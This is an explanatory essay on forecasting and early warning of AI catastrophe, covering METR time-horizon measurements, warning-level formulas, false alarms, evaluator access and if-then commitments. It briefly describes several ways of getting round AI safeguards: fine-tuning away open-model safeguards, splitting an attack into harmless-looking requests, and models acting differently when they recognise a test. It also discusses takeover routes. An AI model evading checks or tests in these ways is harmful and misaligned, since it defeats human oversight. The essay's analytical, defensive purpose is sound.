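Another approach is to forecast the steps that would come before a catastrophe. Samotsvety (2024), a small forecasting group, published probabilities for a list of possible precursors of existential risk. Its members' estimates ranged from 2% to 2.5% for biological weapons and from 0.8% to 10% for unintentional biological or chemical disasters. The forecasters should first compare their reasoning about unintentional disasters, where their estimates differ more. Their close agreement about biological weapons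 does not establish that those estimates are accurate.

Forecasting an intermediate step is most useful when people who disagree about the final outcome also disagree about that step. Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance that AI-assisted hackers will black out a large city within three years, and an optimist gives 5%. If it happens, the optimist has good reason to reconsider her view of the larger risk. If both say 50%, the blackout won't help settle their dispute, however frightening it is.

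Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. At the Metaculus workshop, forecasters gave a 51% or 68% chance, depending on hardware policy, that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Such figures are easy to misread as the effect of a policy, because governments often adopt strict laws when things are already going badly.

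Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe. Without a strict law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the dangerous world and 1% in the safe one. The law would halve the risk in either world. Legislators have an 80% chance of passing it in the dangerous world, where accidents frighten them, but only a 20% chance in the safe one.

| | Chance that the world is dangerous | Risk of catastrophe |
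|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 80% | 4.1% |
| The law doesn't pass | 20% | 2.8% |

Both forecasts are correct, but a careless reader would conclude that the law increases the risk. To avoid this, forecasters can estimate the law's effect separately for each kind of world, or assume that it passes for reasons unrelated to the danger. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios need the same care, because something that speeds up AI progress, such as an arms race, might also make that progress more dangerous.

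A similar problem arises when forecasters assume that governments will respond. Some members of the 2026 panel expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules, so they doubted that a catastrophe would kill 10% of the world's population. If a minister decided against such rules because these members gave a low probability, their forecast would lose its basis.

### A method that needs no probability

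In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that something has already gone wrong and works out how it happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this in 2026 for a hypothetical terrorist attack that uses AI and meets the casualty or damage figures in the state laws. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they wanted to help prevent such an attack, or at least prepare for a better-informed discussion afterwards so that it doesn't happen again.

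The team concluded that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly protected closed model, which people can use only through its developer. Removing an open model's safeguards through further training costs at most a few thousand dollars, and Casper says Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that users have already altered this way. For closed models, he recommends removing hazardous biology from the training data, training the model to refuse disguised requests, and monitoring conversations and users.

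This supplies the kind of pathway the Breakthrough Journal writers ask for, and it helps a developer find weak points even if people disagree about the chance of an attack. But it can't show how much to spend on fixing them, or whether the money would be better spent on preventing a different disaster. Imagining an attack in detail may also make it seem more likely than it is.

The pre-mortem still relies on forecasts, some of which people can check. Casper says open models reliably trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks an open model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If the gap is much longer, governments will have more time to prepare for attacks that use open models.

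## Detecting danger early enough to act

A correct warning can still come too late, because governments and companies need time to prepare. The lead time between the warning and the danger has to be longer than the time people need to measure a capability, decide what to do and respond.

If a developer tests its models once a month, up to a month can pass before anyone notices a change. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. If managers and regulators then need six weeks to decide, and engineers need three months to build new safeguards, those safeguards could arrive about six months after the change.

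### Setting the warning level

If a capability grows steadily, a regulator can work backwards from the level at which it becomes dangerous. Let D be the dangerous level, W the warning level, T the total response time and d the time the capability takes to double. During the response the capability doubles T/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). The warning comes just in time if W × 2^(T/d) equals D, which gives:

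W = D × 2^(−T/d)

With a doubling time of four months, one and a half doublings occur during a six-month response, so the warning has to come at about 35% of the dangerous level. For a nine-month response, the warning has to come at about 21%.

The best-known estimates of AI's doubling time track METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. From 2019 to early 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher.

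| Doubling time | Warning level for a six-month response | Warning level for a nine-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 55% | 41% |
| 165 days | 46% | 32% |
| 131 days | 38% | 23% |
| 4 months | 35% | 21% |
| 2 months | 13% | 4% |

A warning level is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator decides a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of one person's work. If time horizons double every four months and the response takes six months, the warning should come at 57 hours. But in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The regulator could have acted at 16 hours, about thirteen months before the danger level, but it would have imposed costly safeguards long before they were needed. If it had waited, it would have had no reliable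 way to tell a 20-hour model from a 100-hour one.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Even below that ceiling, the measurements are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". If the true figure was 66 hours, the model was about ten months further along than the central estimate implied. A cautious regulator would compare the top of the interval with the warning level. Here that is equivalent to dividing the warning level by 5.5, which lowers the level for a six-month warning from 35% of the dangerous level to about 6%.

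The formula also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. The formula is therefore more reliable for long tasks, though METR's set had few very long ones.

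### When progress is abrupt

A new model can jump well past the warning level. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If a model just below the 35% warning level were followed by one that improved on it by the same factor of 2.4, the new model would start at about 85% of the dangerous level and, at the usual pace, danger would be less than a month away. To allow for such jumps, a regulator can divide the warning level by the largest jump it expects between tests, which here would lower it to about 15%. Testing models partway through training would make the jumps smaller.

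Gradual improvement can also look like a jump. If an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Testers who measure only complete attacks would see a sudden leap, but they could see the model improving all along if they also measured each step.

The doubling time can also shrink. If a capability that had doubled every four months began to double every two, a warning at 35% would give three months' notice instead of six. This is a realistic concern, since METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the doubling time was four months before the acceleration, the warning level needed for six months' notice could be anywhere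 from 26% down to 4%.

Few specialists expected such a speed-up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected progress to speed up by no more than 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

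Some people think the lead time has already run out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. If that happened, a nine-month response that starts now would finish at least three months too late. Most people who fear an AI takeover, however, expect such extreme dangers to be a few years away.

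### False alarms and misses

Lowering the warning level gives more time to act but produces more false alarms. When dangerous models are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only about 16% of the 116 alarms are real.

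An alarm from such a test is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of danger. If developers give every flagged model a second test that is just as accurate and errs for unrelated reasons, about 26 alarms remain, and 62% of them are real. But the two tests together miss about four dangerous models, twice as many as the first test alone.

Acting on the first alarm may still be sensible. If an alarm has a 15% chance of being real, the break-even rule justifies a delay that costs $1 billion as long as the delay would prevent at least about $6.7 billion of damage if the alarm is real.

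A needless delay mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a missed danger may harm people who never used the product. A developer that chooses its own test therefore has a reason to make it less sensitive. For example, it might adopt a version that wrongly flags only 1% of safe models but catches only half of the dangerous ones. About half of the alarms would then be real, so the test would look more trustworthy. The industry would avoid 88 false alarms, but ten dangerous models would get through instead of two.

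A government could compensate developers for delays that prove unnecessary, though that would reward them for building models that look dangerous. It could also let an independent body choose the test, since deciding how many dangerous models the test can miss is partly a decision about other people's safety.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the most influential warnings are closer to false alarms, because forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and the gap is growing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. METR's tests had already given Opus 4.6 a score of about 12 hours in February. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but if a 12-hour score corresponds to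 about three hours of real work, a warning based on METR's tests could come two doublings, or eight months, too early.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. This is a serious gap because the clearest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. His argument is still a good reason to directly measure the work that matters. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to report such indicators.

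### What tests and outside evaluators can miss

Tests like METR's also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to limits that METR itself acknowledged. A computer can score every task, the models don't have to deal with other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. These conditions could make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a real attacker has to deal with defenders and may not get a second try.

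METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

Public tests can also make the situation look safer than it is, because they don't cover every model. In mid-2026 METR had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The most capable models may not be public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result may not carry over to ordinary use.

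Outside evaluators can examine unreleased models if a company gives them access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found the doubled pace, is the best recent example of what such access can reveal, and of how slowly people may recognise that a model has reached a limit.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate the work. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which its policy calls for stronger precautions. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic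 then stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed that threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

Outsiders can't tell exactly when that happened. METR began its review on 12 August and published its findings on 5 November. A capability that doubles every four months would grow by more than 60% in that time.

METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers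 a roadmap and make the risks worse. He may be right, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the information secret.

The missing evidence affects how early a warning has to come. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that one unusually large training run gave Anthropic's scores a one-off boost, and that the underlying pace of progress is only about 1.4 times the old one. If the old doubling time was four months, a response that takes six months would need a warning at 23% of the dangerous level, compared with 12.5% if the pace has doubled. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. The public can't tell who is right without seeing the redacted evidence.

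METR's access also depends on Anthropic's consent. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt whether an evaluator that relies on a company's cooperation can serve as a check on that company. Anthropic plans to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which should shorten the delay before outsiders learn of a change, but companies can usually withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

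### Accidents, monitoring and whistleblowers

Accidents are harder to dismiss than test scores, but they provide a warning only after something has gone wrong. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, published on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the event. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines don't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Many harms, each too small to report, may also add up to a serious one.

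A developer that monitors how people use a released model may find misuse while it is still going on. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work, and spent about ten days working out its extent and blocking accounts. The attackers targeted around thirty organisations and broke into a few. They had divided the operation into harmless-looking requests and pretended to be testing a client's defences.

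A developer can't watch people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so Anthropic would have seen nothing if those attackers had used one. Monitors are also better at finding misuse that someone has already imagined. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list possible misuses of their systems.

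Employees may notice a danger before outsiders can measure it. A public protest such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 can prompt an investigation, but it gives outsiders little they can verify, because employees usually can't publish confidential evidence. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, so they can share evidence without making it public.

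Employees can also be wrong about what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Would there be checkpoints before extinction?

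In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that people would know in advance if extinction from AI were becoming a credible danger. They wrote that species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing their environment. They thought AI would have to pass visible checkpoints before it could do any of these things.

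People could intervene on each of three routes by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe. To take humanity's resources, the system would still need people to mine metals, run power stations and build chips, unless the whole economy were automated, which would require long and obvious advances in robotics. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and people could object when governments started building such weapons. To damage the climate seriously, it would need an enormous expansion of data centres, which people would have to build.

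Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could manipulate people into doing this work for it. They recommend countering this with training and anti-deception software, much as organisations now counter phishing. They oppose making research on extinction a global priority while the checkpoints are still far off, but they don't want all of it to stop.

Factories and power stations take years to build, and people can see them from a distance. This makes them better warning signs than a test score known only to a developer. But the response may take years too. If the automated share of chip production doubled every two years and reversing the automation took four, governments would have to act by the time the share reached a quarter of the dangerous level. Few people would find that level alarming, and the companies involved would be making money.

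Accumulative harm, which builds up through many smaller disruptions until society can't recover, could pass these checkpoints without anyone seeing a reason to stop. Each new use of AI in a factory, bank or ministry might be worthwhile on its own. By the time the combined effect was clear, people might depend on the systems too much to remove them. Companies have visibly built many more data centres since 2023, but nobody has agreed on how many would be too many.

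Fast progress could also defeat the argument, because some routes to disaster don't require an automated economy. A system that helped someone design and release a pathogen could kill huge numbers of people while human workers still ran every mine and power station. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could cause mass death, but they expect a superintelligent AI to preserve the people it depends on. That expectation doesn't cover a terrorist, or a system that places little value on its own survival. A permanent dictatorship could also avoid the checkpoints, since it would still have human workers.

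The proposal would work better with numerical limits. A government could decide now what share of an industry may run without people, how to measure that share, and what to do when it exceeds the limit. The checkpoint would then require a decision instead of relying on somebody to become alarmed in time.

### Deciding in advance what to do

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described promises of this form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

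People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the commitment to impose almost no burden until then, while someone who expects it next year gets protection in time. They can also agree without settling on a definition of existential catastrophe.

Suppose Naam and Cotra both accept that outside evaluators should approve further training once OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. The doubling formula doesn't suit this measure, because a percentage can't keep doubling. The success rate rose by 23 points from March to October, or about 3.3 points a month. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about ten months. If preparation takes six months, it would have to begin when the success rate reaches about 60%.

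Flood planners use a broader version called adaptive planning. They take some measures immediately, choose signposts to watch, and set the value of each signpost that will trigger the next measure. Britain's Environment Agency tracks sea level and other conditions along the Thames and plans to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences can be ready by 2070. The agency could start the plan without settling how far the sea would eventually rise.

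A plan for AI might look like this, with invented triggers:

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The top of the confidence interval reaches 35% of the dangerous level | Developers start building the necessary safeguards |
| Research tasks completed without help | 60% | Evaluators prepare to review further training |
| Time by which open models trail closed ones | Less than three months | Governments bring forward defences against attacks that use open models |
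| Range of the tests | The best model is too capable for them to measure | Developers treat the warning level as reached until better tests exist |

The rule in the last row addresses the problem METR ran into at 16 hours. Without it, a developer could treat the lack of a reliable measurement as permission to continue. The rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests before its models become too capable for the old ones to measure.

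Plans like this fail if the danger arises in a way that no signpost covers, and they can also fail if a signpost's condition is ambiguous. Two people could disagree about whether METR's estimate of 1.97 meant that Anthropic had reached a factor of two, especially since the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A better rule would specify the measure, the baseline and whether to use the central estimate or the top of the interval.

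Flood planners also have advantages that AI regulators lack. The sea rises slowly, and nobody profits from understating its level. An AI developer may influence the measurement and, if its commitment is voluntary, withdraw it shortly before the condition applies, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Even if a developer keeps its commitment, a competitor that made none may continue building its system.

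Even when a company admits that a condition has been met, the response may not be ready. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic had planned to have much stronger protection against theft, and close monitoring of its AI development, by the time it reached its threshold for research acceleration. After announcing that it had crossed the threshold, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. A commitment could prevent this by including a default response and a deadline. For example, the next training run couldn't start if the safeguards weren't in place within 30 days.
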